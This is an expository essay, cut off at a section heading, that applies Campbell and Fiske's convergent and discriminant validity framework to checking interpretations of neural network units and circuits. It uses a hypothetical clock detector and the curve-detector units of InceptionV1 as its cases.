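# Convergent and discriminant validity as a standard for interpretations of neural network internals

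## Interpretations of model internals and four ways to check them

A neural network computes its output in layers. Each layer multiplies the previous layer's outputs by weights learned in training, adds up the results and passes the sums through a simple function. The resulting numbers are the layer's activations. Developers choose the architecture and the training procedure, but nobody chooses what any particular activation will represent. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work this out by examining activations and weights in relation to the network's behaviour. Many of their results are interpretations, which are claims in words about what some part of a network represents or does, such as "this neuron detects curves" or "this direction represents truth".

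### Units, directions and features

The smallest part of a network that researchers usually interpret is the unit. A unit is a single neuron or, in image networks, a channel, which is one neuron's calculation repeated at every position of the image. For an input x, the unit has an activation a(x), and it "fires" when a(x) is high.

A layer with 500 units turns each input into a list of 500 numbers. One can treat the list, h, as a point in a 500-dimensional space, and then nothing obliges anyone to study it unit by unit. A direction is a weighted combination of units, with the value

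w·h = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w₅₀₀h₅₀₀

A unit is simply the direction in which one weight is 1 and all the others are 0.

Researchers moved from interpreting units to interpreting directions because some neurons respond to several unrelated things. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and it found no common element among the three. Such neurons are called polysemantic, and no single label fits them. The paper conjectured that the real building blocks of a network are features, which correspond to directions and only sometimes line up with single neurons. A feature is thus a direction proposed as something the network itself represents. Many features studied today come from sparse autoencoders, small auxiliary networks that rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions.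 *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the language model Claude 3 Sonnet and found that randomly chosen features were on average easier to interpret, and more specific, than randomly chosen neurons.

Researchers disagree about how much the word "feature" implies. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, use it for any subspace of the activations, whose meaning must then be established. For Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a feature's activation must both predict a concept and be causally relevant to it, so calling a direction a feature already makes a claim about the model's behaviour. The weaker usage is safer while the evidence is still being examined, because a label that sounds right is easy to find. *Feature Visualization* (2017) reports that even random directions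 often seem interpretable, though less often than single neurons do.

### What an interpretation claims

The interpretation "this unit detects curves" contains at least four claims: curves in the input activate the unit, little or nothing else activates it, the rest of the network uses the unit's activity, and the network uses it for something related to curves, such as assembling circles.

Either of these can be true without the other. A unit could respond only to curves while every later layer ignores it, or it could strongly affect the output for reasons that have little to do with curves. *Curve Detectors*, a detailed study of such units in InceptionV1, separates three claims on the input side: that curves themselves cause the firing, rather than something correlated with them; that the unit responds to curves of many sizes, colours and textures; and that it has no secondary function.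 On the output side, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that an experiment can show that a component matters without showing what computation it performs.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides claims about a feature more finely, into six levels. At the lowest level, a decoder can extract information about the feature from the activations. At the highest, an account of the network in terms of features predicts the results of experiments it was not fitted to. Evidence for one level does not necessarily support the next. Joshi and colleagues complain that published work often ignores this difference. For instance, a description that predicts when a feature will activate on new text supports a claim about correlation, but papers present it as the concept the feature stands for.

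Suppose an image classifier sorts photographs into several hundred classes, including "wall clock", and a researcher labels one of its units a clock detector. The label is wrong, because the unit responds to arcs roughly the size of a clock's rim, whatever object they belong to. *Curve Detectors* notes that one might mistake a real unit for a clock detector in this way, since many of the images that most excited it were clocks.

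### Exemplar search

The simplest check is to look at which inputs make the unit fire. A researcher runs a large dataset through the network, records a(x) for every input, and inspects the dozen or so inputs with the highest values. A person or a language model then labels the unit with whatever those inputs share.

Exemplar search addresses the claim about what activates the unit. Interpreting its result requires assuming that the property people notice in the top inputs is the one that raised the activation. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) gives several reasons to doubt this assumption. Interpreters may project their own concepts onto a model that works with different ones, the procedure yields plausible labels even for arbitrarily chosen directions, and the evidence is correlational. Automated labelling also assumes that every neuron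 responds to something distinctive and that the concept a model generates for it is accurate. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) aims to remove both of these assumptions.

The top twenty images for the clock detector are all wall clocks, because nothing else in this dataset has such a crisp rim. Bicycle wheels and dinner plates also activate the unit, but slightly less, so a researcher who looks only at the top twenty does not see them. Sampling inputs from the whole range of activations would help here, and would also give some evidence about whether anything besides clocks activates the unit. It would not help if the dataset contained no wheels or plates.

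### Synthesized inputs

Instead of searching for an input, one can build it. The network's calculations are differentiable, which means that for any image one can work out how a small change to each pixel would change the unit's activation. The usual procedure starts from random noise, nudges every pixel in the direction that raises the activation, and repeats this many times. It approximates

x̂ = argmaxₓ [a(x) − λR(x)]

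Here R(x) is a penalty on unnatural images and λ sets its strength. *Feature Visualization* shows that without this penalty, optimization produces a noisy, high-frequency pattern that excites the unit strongly but from which a person can learn almost nothing. Some researchers penalize fine-grained noise directly. Others shift, rotate or rescale the image slightly before each step, so that only patterns that survive these changes can build up. Others use a second model that has learned what photographs look like. A stronger constraint makes the picture more natural, but it also makes it harder to tell which parts came from the unit and which from the constraint.

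Optimizing an image to activate a unit gives causal evidence about the input. Olah and colleagues argue that everything in the finished image is there because it made the unit fire more, whereas a photograph can also contain things that don't affect the unit. The method assumes that an image at the extreme of the unit's range resembles what drives the unit on ordinary inputs. It also gives weak evidence about whether anything else activates the unit, since each run tends to produce one extreme example. One remedy is to optimize several images at once and reward differences between them. In a case from *Feature Visualization*, a single optimized image suggested that a unit detected the tops of dogs' heads. A varied set included images without eyes and suggested that the unit detected fur texture instead. Examples from the dataset broadly confirmed this, and they included a spoon with the colour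 and texture of fur.

Optimization would probably produce arcs with short strokes across them for the clock detector, because real curve detectors respond slightly more strongly when there are small lines perpendicular to the curve. To a researcher who has just looked at twenty clocks, this would look like a dial with minute marks. If the constraint came from a model trained on photographs, the image might even include clock hands.

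Inputs built by hand are more useful here. The researcher can draw a bare arc on a grey background and a square clock with hands and numerals. If the arc activates the unit and the square clock does not, the label is wrong.

### Ablation, patching and steering

The two methods so far concern what makes a unit fire. Ablation concerns what happens afterwards. The researcher runs the network as usual, but overwrites the unit's activation with some fixed value c, and compares the outputs:

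Δ(x) = f(x) − f(x; a ← c)

The output f might be the network's score for "wall clock", or its accuracy over a whole test set. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) lists the common options for c, including zero, the unit's mean activation, and the activation from some other input. Heimersheim and Nanda, in *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), consider the mean slightly more principled than zero, because an activation of zero has no special meaning in the network.

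A large Δ supports the claim that the network uses the unit. To get from there to an interpretation one has to assume that the output changed because the network lost the information named in the label, and did not simply suffer general damage. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested this assumption on circuits, sets of components that together are supposed to produce a behaviour, in five language models. They compared the removal of each circuit with the removal of a random set of the same size and the same mix of component types:

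necessity = [accuracy without the random set − accuracy without the circuit] ÷ accuracy of the intact model

Circuits built from attention heads and whole processing blocks passed this first comparison for most tasks, so removing them did more than general damage. Li and Subramani then removed the circuits of other tasks. Accuracy on a task fell almost as far as when they had removed the task's own circuit. The gap averaged 0.7 percentage points with one circuit-finding method and 5.4 with another. A researcher who had run only the first comparison could have reported a circuit specific to addition, although its components served nearly every task.

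Ablation can also miss a unit that matters. Heimersheim and Nanda describe "backup" components that take over when another component fails, and cite a study in which the backups compensated for about 70% of the lost effect.

In the invented case, removing the unit lowers accuracy on clocks, which supports the label. Accuracy on bicycles and plates may fall just as far, but someone testing a clock detector has no particular reason to check them.

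Activation patching is a more controlled form of ablation. The replacement value comes from a second input, chosen to differ from the first in one respect. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, the researcher runs a language model on "The Louvre is in" and saves the activations. The researcher then runs it on "The Colosseum is in", replacing the activation at one component with the saved one. If the answer shifts from "Rome" towards "Paris", that component carries information about the landmark. The choice of inputs determines what the experiment can detect. If the first prompt were an Italian translation of the second, the same procedure would locate information about the language instead.

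The direction of copying also affects the result. Copying an activation from an altered input into an intact run tests whether the component is necessary for the behaviour, and copying from the intact input into the altered run tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour. When either of two components can produce the behaviour alone, breaking one changes nothing, but restoring one brings the behaviour back.

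For the clock detector, a natural pair of photographs would be a kitchen wall with a clock and the same wall bare. Patching the unit shifts the score for "wall clock" as expected, but the photographs differ in an arc as well as a clock. If a round plate hangs on the bare wall where the clock was, both photographs contain the arc, and patching a unit that responds to arcs should do almost nothing.

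In steering, the researcher adds a multiple of a direction to the activations, h ← h + αw, and observes the output. This tests whether more of the direction is enough to push the network towards some behaviour. Steering along the clock detector would raise the score for "wall clock", and probably for "dinner plate" too. By the standard that Joshi and colleagues apply to such interventions, the experiment would support the claim that changing the unit changes the output under the tested conditions, but would leave open whether the unit is the network's mechanism for recognizing clocks.

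None of these interventions establishes what the network uses the unit for. Hu and colleagues recommend stating the supposed role in advance and using it to predict which later quantities should change and which should stay the same. Olah and colleagues instead followed the weights from curve detectors into the next layers and found that the units that receive input from them respond to circles, spirals and other curved shapes.

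### Probing

Probing turns the order of work around. It starts from a property and looks for it in the activations. The researcher labels each input with the property's value z (clock or no clock), records the activations h of some layer, and trains a small classifier, the probe, to predict z from h. The linear kind goes back to *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). It predicts "yes" when w·h + b is greater than zero, so training a linear probe amounts to finding a direction. Its score is its accuracy on n inputs that it did not see in training:

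accuracy = (number of inputs for which the prediction equals z) ÷ n

High probe accuracy shows that the property can be predicted from information in the layer. This supports a claim about what a direction responds to. Concluding that the network represents the property for use in its own computation requires assuming that later layers read the same information, which the procedure does not test. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) attributes this problem to training the network and the probe separately, each without reference to the other's task. A flexible probe may also memorize its training labels. One control is to train a second probe on random labels and subtract its accuracy from that of the first.

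Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, showed that probing and patching can give different results. They trained an image model to count black shapes on a grid. In the final layers, probes could read the total count from the activations at a shape's position with over 90% accuracy, but patching those activations did not change the model's answer. In the middle layers, probes did much worse at the same positions, but patching could change the answer from one to two. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found a similar mismatch in language models. They decomposed a probe for true and false statements into sparse autoencoder features and found that the features closest to the probe's direction were not necessarily the ones the model used.

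A probe for clocks would do well on the layer that contains the clock detector, and it would probably give that unit a large weight, because a large clean arc is a good sign of a clock in a random sample of photographs. If the "no clock" examples included enough wheels and plates, the unit would stop being useful to the probe and its weight would shrink.

### When the methods agree

Exemplar search, synthesized images, ablation and probing all supported the clock label, even though it is false. The researcher ran each method correctly, in its usual form, and got the same result a true clock detector would have given.

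In psychometrics, the study of psychological measurement, convergent validity is agreement between different methods of measuring the same trait. Here, the trait is the property that the interpretation names. Discriminant validity is evidence that a measure does not correlate strongly with measures of other traits. Campbell and Fiske combined the two requirements in 1959 in a table of correlations called the multitrait-multimethod matrix. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts their approach to test whether AI benchmarks for one concept agree with each other more than with benchmarks for different concepts. The clock label has convergent support from four methods but no discriminant support, because nobody measured the unit's response to arcs.

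Interpretability research has tended to rely on agreement between methods. According to Sharkey and colleagues, many attempts to validate a description just apply a second description method and count the hypothesis as refuted if the two conflict. Olah and colleagues go further and regard an optimized image together with dataset examples as "already quite a strong argument". This is reasonable, because optimization supplies the causal link, while real images show how the unit responds in practice and may reveal a second kind of stimulus. But the argument depends on the two methods going wrong in different ways, and for the clock detector they did not. The exemplars, the ablation test set and the probe labels all came from the same photographs, in which clocks and arcs nearly always occur together, and the exemplars shaped how the researcher read the optimized image. When does agreement among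 these methods confirm an interpretation, and when does it only repeat a shared mistake?

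## Convergent and discriminant validity, and the matrix that tests them together

Psychologists faced the same question about the tests they devised in the early twentieth century for courtesy, leadership, social intelligence and many other traits. They often defended a new test by showing that its scores correlated with another measure of the same trait. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, argued that nobody can interpret such a correlation on its own.

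They treated every test as a trait-method unit, meaning a trait joined to one particular way of measuring it. Scores on a courtesy questionnaire depend partly on how courteous people are and partly on how they fill in questionnaires. Some people agree with almost any statement, for instance. One can write this as

score = trait part + method part + random error

Two sets of scores correlate if they share either the trait part or the method part. The psychologist E. L. Thorndike suspected a shared method in 1920, when ratings of teachers' intelligence correlated .63 with ratings of their voices. Presumably the raters' general impression of each teacher had influenced both ratings.

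Agreement therefore counts for more when the methods differ. Campbell and Fiske placed reliability and validity on a single scale, with reliability as agreement between measurements made in nearly the same way and validity as agreement between measurements made in very different ways. Comparing the results of exemplar search on two halves of one photograph collection tests reliability. Comparing exemplar search with ablation comes closer to testing validity, but how close depends on what the two procedures share.

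Even when very different methods agree, it can be unclear which trait they are measuring. A psychologist who proposes a trait called social intelligence is claiming that it differs from general intelligence. Campbell and Fiske wrote that "one cannot define without implying distinctions", and those distinctions need testing too. A test can fail because it correlates too highly with tests of a trait it isn't meant to measure.

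### Reading the matrix

Checking both requirements takes at least two traits and two methods. Campbell and Fiske illustrated the procedure with invented data for three traits (A, B and C) and three methods. This is the part for the first two methods, where A₁ means trait A measured by method 1:

| | A₁ | B₁ | C₁ | A₂ | B₂ | C₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A₁ | (.89) | | | | | |
| B₁ | .51 | (.89) | | | | |
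| C₁ | .38 | .37 | (.76) | | | |
| A₂ | **.57** | .22 | .09 | (.93) | | |
| B₂ | .22 | **.57** | .10 | .68 | (.94) | |
| C₂ | .11 | .11 | **.46** | .59 | .58 | (.84) |

The values in parentheses are reliabilities. The bold values, which Campbell and Fiske call the validity diagonal, are correlations between two methods of measuring the same trait. The triangles directly below the reliabilities contain correlations between different traits measured by the same method, such as A₁ and B₁. The remaining values, on either side of the bold diagonal, are correlations between measures that share neither trait nor method.

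Campbell and Fiske set four criteria:

1. The values on the validity diagonal should be clearly above zero and large enough to be worth pursuing. This is the evidence for convergence.
2. Each of them should exceed the correlations between measures that share neither trait nor method. A₁ and A₂ correlate .57, while A₁ correlates only .22 with B₂ and .11 with C₂.
3. Each should also exceed the correlations between different traits measured by the same method. For A₁ this holds, though not by much, since it correlates .51 with B₁. For A₂ it fails, because A₂ correlates .68 with B₂.
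4. The traits should relate to each other in the same pattern whatever the methods. Here A and B are the most closely related pair in every triangle.

The matrix also gives a rough measure of method variance. Trait A measured by method 1 correlates .51 with trait B measured by the same method, but .22 with trait B measured by method 2. If the tests are about equally reliable, the difference comes from the shared method.

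Methods 2 and 3 agree better than methods 1 and 2 do, with a correlation of .67 for trait A. But their correlations between different traits are also higher, at .32 to .43. Campbell and Fiske attribute this to overlap between the two methods, which raises all the correlations in the block. A researcher who looked only at the validity diagonal would choose the least independent pair of methods as the best evidence.

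Real data mostly looked worse than the invented table. In a 1934 study of schoolchildren, courtesy and honesty correlated .74 when classmates rated both, but classmates' ratings of courtesy correlated .13 with a word-association test of courtesy. In another study, people's attitudes to their fathers and to their bosses correlated .64 when both were measured by interview, which could have been taken as evidence of a general attitude to authority. But attitudes to fathers and to peers correlated .65 in the same interviews, and the interview measure of attitudes to bosses correlated –.10 with a checklist measure of the same attitudes.

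### A test of social intelligence that measured something else

The best-known case of a test failing on discriminant grounds is the George Washington Social Intelligence Test. In a 1936 study, R. L. Thorndike correlated its subtests with those of a general test of mental alertness. Campbell and Fiske rearranged six of the ten subtests into a matrix with two traits (social intelligence and mental alertness) and three "methods" (memory, comprehension and vocabulary).

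The three social subtests correlated no more strongly with each other than with tests of general ability. Their correlations with each other were .30, .23 and .31, an average of .28, while correlations between social and general subtests averaged .33 even when the subtests used different methods. The subtest on recognizing people's mental states correlated .47 with an ordinary vocabulary test, and the one on sense of humour correlated .48 with ordinary comprehension. Without these comparisons, the correlations among the social subtests could suggest a real but weakly measured trait.

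*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* compared 56 benchmarks using the rankings of 53 models. For capabilities such as reasoning and knowledge, benchmarks for different concepts often correlated as strongly as benchmarks for the same concept. A version of the BBQ benchmark designed to measure bias ranked models more like reasoning benchmarks than like other bias benchmarks. In some cases, benchmarks with the same scoring format or task structure correlated more strongly than benchmarks for the same concept. These results concern models' behavior rather than their internals, but they show that method variance affects tests of models as well as tests of people.

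### Correcting the matrix for noise

A low correlation in the matrix can mean that two measures have little in common, or only that one of them is noisy. If the measures have reliabilities r₁ and r₂, random error multiplies their correlation by √(r₁r₂). Correcting for this raises the correlation between A₁ and A₂ from .57 to about .63, and the correlation between C₁ and C₂, which are less reliable, from .46 to .58.

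Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, build a correction of this kind into the matrix. They measure every combination of trait and method with several items, and fit a model that separates what the items have in common from the error in each. The matrix then contains the correlations between these common parts, called latent correlations. They also turn the criteria into statistical tests. For example, they estimate how far the average validity correlation exceeds the average correlation between different traits, and give a standard error for the difference.

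Marsh and colleagues list five guidelines. The first three, convergence and the two comparisons that follow it, are unchanged. For the fourth, the pattern of relationships, they use a similarity index, which is the correlation between one method's list of inter-trait correlations and another's. In the table above, the lists are (.51, .38, .37) and (.68, .59, .58), and the index is above .99, although three pairs of numbers are weak evidence. Under the fifth guideline, which is new, the lists should also have similar averages. The averages here are .42 and .62, so method 2 probably adds more variance of its own than method 1.

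Marsh and colleagues also treat traits and methods symmetrically, because what counts as a method depends on the question. Campbell and Fiske had already noticed this in Thorndike's data. When they treated comprehension and vocabulary as the traits, and social or abstract content as the method, both traits showed some validity.

### Traits, methods and correlations in a network

For a network, the trait is the property named in an interpretation, and the methods are procedures such as exemplar search, ablation and probing. Correlation is harder to translate, because psychologists compute it across people, each of whom has a score on every test. For a network, researchers must choose some other population.

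The units of a layer could serve as the cases over which the correlations are computed. A researcher could score each of the 500 units in the clock detector's layer for clocks, wheels and plates, using three methods. The exemplar search score is the share of the unit's top twenty images that contain the object, the ablation score is the accuracy lost on that object's class, and the probing score is the size of the unit's weight in a probe for the object. Each combination of object and method gives a list of 500 scores, and the correlations between the nine lists fill the matrix.

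If the layer contained real clock detectors, the units that scored high for clocks under exemplar search would also score high for clocks under ablation, and noticeably lower for wheels. If it contained arc detectors instead, the exemplar score for clocks would predict the ablation score for wheels almost as well as it predicted the ablation score for clocks. Interpreting a single unit likewise requires comparing that unit's scores for clocks, wheels and plates under each method.

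The strength of a discriminant test depends heavily on which traits are compared. Campbell and Fiske thought two clearly different methods were enough for a minimal test of convergence, but they saw no way to show that a trait differs from every other trait. Their example was social poise, which is easy to distinguish from aesthetic interests but should also be distinguishable from leadership. By the same reasoning, showing that a unit does not respond to trees would give little support to the clock label.

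Researchers who study circuits usually have sets of components to compare, not scores. The usual measure is the Jaccard index, the number of components in both sets divided by the number in either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| ÷ |A ∪ B|

Mechanistic Validity, an online framework for judging claims about circuits, proposes using this index or a correlation of importance scores to build the matrix. The project, which last updated its taxonomy of claims and evidence in May 2026, offers no new measurement method. Its example uses two tasks for the small language model GPT-2. In indirect object identification (IOI), the model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In Greater-Than, it completes "The war lasted from 1732 to 17" with a number above 32. One method estimates the effect of patching each connection, and the other inspects the weights without running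 the model. The proposed ordering is

J(IOI by patching, IOI by weights) > J(IOI by patching, Greater-Than by patching) > J(IOI by patching, Greater-Than by weights)

The left-hand value should exceed the other two, as in Campbell and Fiske's second and third criteria. Campbell and Fiske never required the inequality between the middle and right-hand values, which only describes what happens when a method adds variance of its own. Two methods that add no such variance would give equal values in those positions, which would wrongly count as a failure under the proposal.

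Mechanistic Validity also suggests reading an overlap above 0.6 between independent methods as strong convergence and one below 0.3 as a warning, without data to support these thresholds. They cannot suit every case, because overlap depends on the size of the sets. Two random selections of a tenth of a model's components have a Jaccard index of about 0.05. They also agree on about 82% of the components, since both leave most of them out. For yes-or-no judgements about membership, Mechanistic Validity's *F03 — Convergent Validity* uses Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this:

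κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If two methods agreed on 90% of the components, kappa would be (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ 0.18, or about 0.44.

### No complete matrix, and one that is partly filled

Nobody appears to have published a complete multitrait-multimethod matrix for the internals of a neural network. Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* of the IOI circuit sets out a matrix of two tasks and two methods, but it has question marks for every comparison except one, an estimated overlap of about 0.61 between patching and weight analysis. The project gives no source for that estimate.

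Li and Subramani come closest to such a matrix, although they did not design their study as one. Besides removing circuits, they measured how much the circuits overlapped across six tasks and two methods, EAP-IG and RelP. Both methods are fast approximations to activation patching. EAP-IG uses gradients averaged between two inputs, and RelP changes how gradients flow back through the network. They applied both methods to whole components (attention heads and the MLP blocks between them, which are layers of ordinary neurons) and to single neurons.

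| Average Jaccard overlap | Whole components | Single neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Same task, different methods | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| Different tasks, both by EAP-IG | 0.56 | at most 0.12 |
| Different tasks, both by RelP | about 0.38 | at most 0.12 |
| Different tasks, different methods | no figure | no figure |

For whole components, the third criterion fails badly. EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks resemble each other much more than the EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task do. For single neurons, the criterion holds on average, but only by a small margin.

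Part of the failure occurs because EAP-IG strongly favours MLP blocks in the Gemma 2 models. Gemma 2 2B has 234 components, and only 26 of them are MLP blocks. A circuit containing a tenth of all components has room for about 24, so EAP-IG selects nearly every MLP block for nearly every task. Its circuits for Boolean logic and IOI were identical in the Gemma 2 models.

Some of the overlap may still reflect machinery that the tasks really share, since removing the shared components damaged most tasks. Campbell and Fiske faced the same ambiguity with tests of mechanical and electrical knowledge, where a general factor accounted for an estimated 61% of the systematic variance. That factor could have reflected general workshop experience or a common skill at multiple-choice tests, and they concluded that only more distinct traits and methods could show which. For circuits, the missing bottom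 row would help. If an addition circuit from EAP-IG overlapped with an IOI circuit from RelP by nearly 0.23, then the agreement between methods on addition would have little to do with addition.

Reliability is another difficulty, because two methods are unlikely to find the same circuit if neither finds it consistently. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared circuits for variants of the same task that differed in complexity, syntax or subject matter. The circuits' most important connections overlapped by 0.30 to 0.66 on average. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) used each of the main families of discovery methods to find several good circuits for the same task that overlapped little.

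Small choices in method can change how much two circuits appear to overlap. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) extracted circuits from models trained to predict the next step of simple proofs. Two models shared most of their selected attention heads when a fixed rule broke ties between equally scored heads, but the overlap fell sharply when Sheng and Fu broke ties at random. They also found little overlap when they compared the same circuits by connections instead of heads. A circuit matrix should therefore include a random baseline and a fixed definition of what is being compared.

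### The arithmetic of shared error

To see how much shared error matters for one interpretation, suppose a method accepts a true interpretation with probability 0.8 and a false one with probability 0.2. Acceptance is four times as likely if the interpretation is true, so its likelihood ratio is 4. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the updated odds. An interpretation that starts with a 20% chance of being true has odds of 1 to 4, and one acceptance raises them to 1 to 1, or 50%.

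If a second method is just as accurate and its errors are independent of the first's, both methods accept a true interpretation with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and a false one with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The likelihood ratio is 16, so acceptance by both raises the probability that the interpretation is true from the prior 20% to 80%.

Now suppose the methods' errors correlate at ρ = 0.5. For two methods with the same acceptance probability p, the chance that both accept is

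p² + ρ·p(1 − p)

This gives 0.64 + 0.08 = 0.72 for true interpretations and 0.04 + 0.08 = 0.12 for false ones. The likelihood ratio is 0.72 ÷ 0.12 = 6, so the probability that the interpretation is true rises from 20% to only 60%. The second method raises the ratio from 4 to 6, whereas an independent method would have raised it to 16. Most of the loss comes from false interpretations, which pass both checks three times as often as they would if the methods were independent.

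The correlation in this formula is measured among only true interpretations or only false ones. Across a mixture of true and false interpretations, two accurate methods with independent errors would still agree, because both would tend to accept the true ones. A high overall rate of agreement therefore cannot show whether the methods share errors. Testing for shared errors requires interpretations whose truth or falsity is known independently of both methods.

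Adding methods does not remove the problem. Suppose that one in ten false interpretations has a flaw that leads every available method to accept it, as the shared photographs did for the clock label. The methods will then jointly accept at least a tenth of false interpretations, so the likelihood ratio of their joint acceptance cannot exceed 10, however many methods there are.

### When varied evidence confirms

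Philosophers of science discuss the same problem under the names of robustness and triangulation. William Wimsatt's *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination* (1981), published in a volume in honour of Campbell, treated detection by several independent means as the mark of something real rather than an artefact. Wimsatt also warned of false robustness. His example was a series of mathematical models in biology that all implied that natural selection between groups has little effect. The models looked independent but shared simplifying assumptions that favoured this conclusion.

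Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann showed in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003) that two agreeing instruments can confirm a hypothesis less than one instrument used twice. In a simple version of their model, an instrument works with probability 0.2, and otherwise gives a positive result at random 20% of the time. Two positive results from a single instrument have a likelihood ratio of 7.25, while one positive result from each of two instruments has a ratio of about 5.1. A broken instrument would seldom give two positive results by luck, so the repetition is evidence that the instrument works.

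That result depends on broken instruments failing at random. In *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* (2013), François Claveau considered systematically biased instruments instead. If a broken instrument always repeats its first answer, using it again adds nothing. With the same numbers, the ratio for one instrument falls to 2.25, and two separate instruments are better. Claveau also found that, between full dependence and full independence, more independence does not always mean more confirmation. Interpretability methods seem closer to Claveau's case, at least where the data are at fault. For example, repeating exemplar search on the same photographs will return the same clocks every time.

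Jonah Schupbach's *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* (2018) is perhaps the most useful of these accounts for choosing an experiment. Schupbach argues that a new method adds relevant variety if it can rule out a rival explanation of the results so far. The obvious rival to the clock label is that the unit responds to arcs. Another method run on the same photographs, however different its procedure, might accept the label with probability 0.8 under either explanation, in which case the likelihood ratio would be 1 and the result wouldn't favor either one.

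Showing the unit a bare arc is a much better test. Suppose a real clock detector would stay inactive with probability 0.8, and an arc detector with probability 0.05. If the unit stayed inactive, that would favour clocks over arcs by a ratio of 16, as much as two independent acceptances in the earlier calculation. This is a discriminant test, and it is informative because it can rule out a specific rival interpretation, so one well-chosen control can provide more evidence than several further methods.

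### Do different methods have to agree?

A possible objection is that methods that measure different things need not agree. If a unit responds to curves but later layers don't use its output, exemplar search will correctly support the curve label and ablation will correctly show no effect.

In 1927, the physicist Percy Bridgman took a strong version of this view, holding that, strictly speaking, each set of measuring operations defines its own concept. Mechanistic Validity applies this to circuits. If "the IOI circuit" just means whatever activation patching returns, then a different result from another method doesn't contradict it. The project instead assumes that circuits are real structures that researchers try to detect with fallible methods, so disagreement between methods is informative.

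Campbell and Fiske answered Bridgman by asking only for *some* convergence between methods, not complete agreement. They argued that researchers who use only one method cannot separate the trait from the method's own contribution. They also denied that measures must correspond one to one. In one of their examples, people took a projective test in which they made up conversations for pictures of groups. Giving opinions in this test predicted disagreeing with others in real discussions. Campbell and Fiske would have accepted this correlation as evidence of validity if a theory had given reason to expect it.

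Researchers should therefore state what an interpretation predicts for each method. "This unit responds to curves" predicts the results of exemplar search and synthesized inputs but not of ablation, so a null result from ablation does not count against it. "The network uses this unit to detect curves" makes predictions for all three. If removing the unit has no effect, the researcher has to consider the possibilities that Campbell and Fiske listed for failed convergence: neither method is adequate, one of them measures something else, or the supposed trait is not a single thing. Ablation would be an inadequate method, for example, if a backup component hid the effect of removing the unit.

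Sometimes the right response is to split a claim into narrower ones. In Huang and Chang's image model, the count could be read at positions where patching did not change the model's answer. The count was therefore present at those positions, but the claim that the model used it from there had no support. Each narrower claim still needs more than one method, because a probe result that only another probe can check may reflect how probes work as much as anything in the network.

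## Curve detectors in an image network, where many methods agree

The imaginary clock detector of the previous sections has a real counterpart. Unit 379 in InceptionV1's layer mixed3b, usually written 3b:379, fires very strongly for many photographs of clocks. Nick Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI studied it in *Curve Detectors* (2020) and concluded that it detects curves, whatever object they belong to. InceptionV1 learned to sort photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, into object categories, with no explicit incentive to find curves.

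Cammarata and colleagues found ten such units in mixed3b, each responding to arcs at a different orientation. They expected to understand the units within a week but spent months on them, partly because they wanted an example that might persuade researchers who doubted that neurons represent anything we can name. Besides the three claims described earlier (causality, generality and purity), they also claimed that the units, as a family, cover every orientation.

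### Separating curves from clocks

Optimized images for the curve units always contain an arc, even when the procedure rewards variety. This supports the claim that arcs cause the units to activate, and makes it unlikely that a unit has two equally strong stimuli. It is weaker evidence of how the units respond to ordinary photographs. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, object that researchers do not always test whether such images are representative.

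Clocks were the obvious confound among real photographs. Cammarata and colleagues used attribution to find which part of a photograph excited the unit. They multiplied each activation in the layer below by its weight into the unit to get the amount each lower unit adds or subtracts for that photograph. Olah and colleagues note that this use of the weights ignores one nonlinear step inside the layer. An optimized image then shows the whole pattern of contributions. In the photographs that excited 3b:379, the pattern traced the curves.

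For a more direct test, Cammarata and colleagues wrote a program that draws bare arcs of any orientation and curvature. Some of these arcs raised the units' activations up to 24 standard deviations above their dataset average, so a plain arc is enough to activate them without a surrounding object such as a clock. The drawings also supplied most of the evidence for generality, since the units responded to arcs with a wide range of radii and to filled and coloured shapes. But barely perceptible changes in orientation or curvature could shift the activation by several standard deviations.

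### Curves against angles

A unit that fires for curves might fire for anything with an edge at the right orientation. This was a serious rival explanation because the curve units do respond somewhat to straight edges within a narrow range of orientations. Cammarata and colleagues tested it by drawing angles and varying them in the same way as the curves.

The units responded to angles in two narrow bands, and in each band a different arm of the angle lined up with the tangent of the curve that the unit responds to. The response was strongest where the bands met, at the angle that most resembled the curve. The researchers then drew a series of shapes that turned gradually from an angle into a smooth arc, and the peak activation rose at every step.

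This is the study's best discriminant evidence, because a detector of oriented edges would not be expected to respond more as the corner became rounder. It supports a graded version of the claim, in which curves excite the unit most and similar shapes excite it less. Cammarata and colleagues regard the weaker responses as a natural by-product of how the network computes curves. They acknowledge that they could not draw every possible shape, so they used angles to represent all the others.

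### What the weak activations contain

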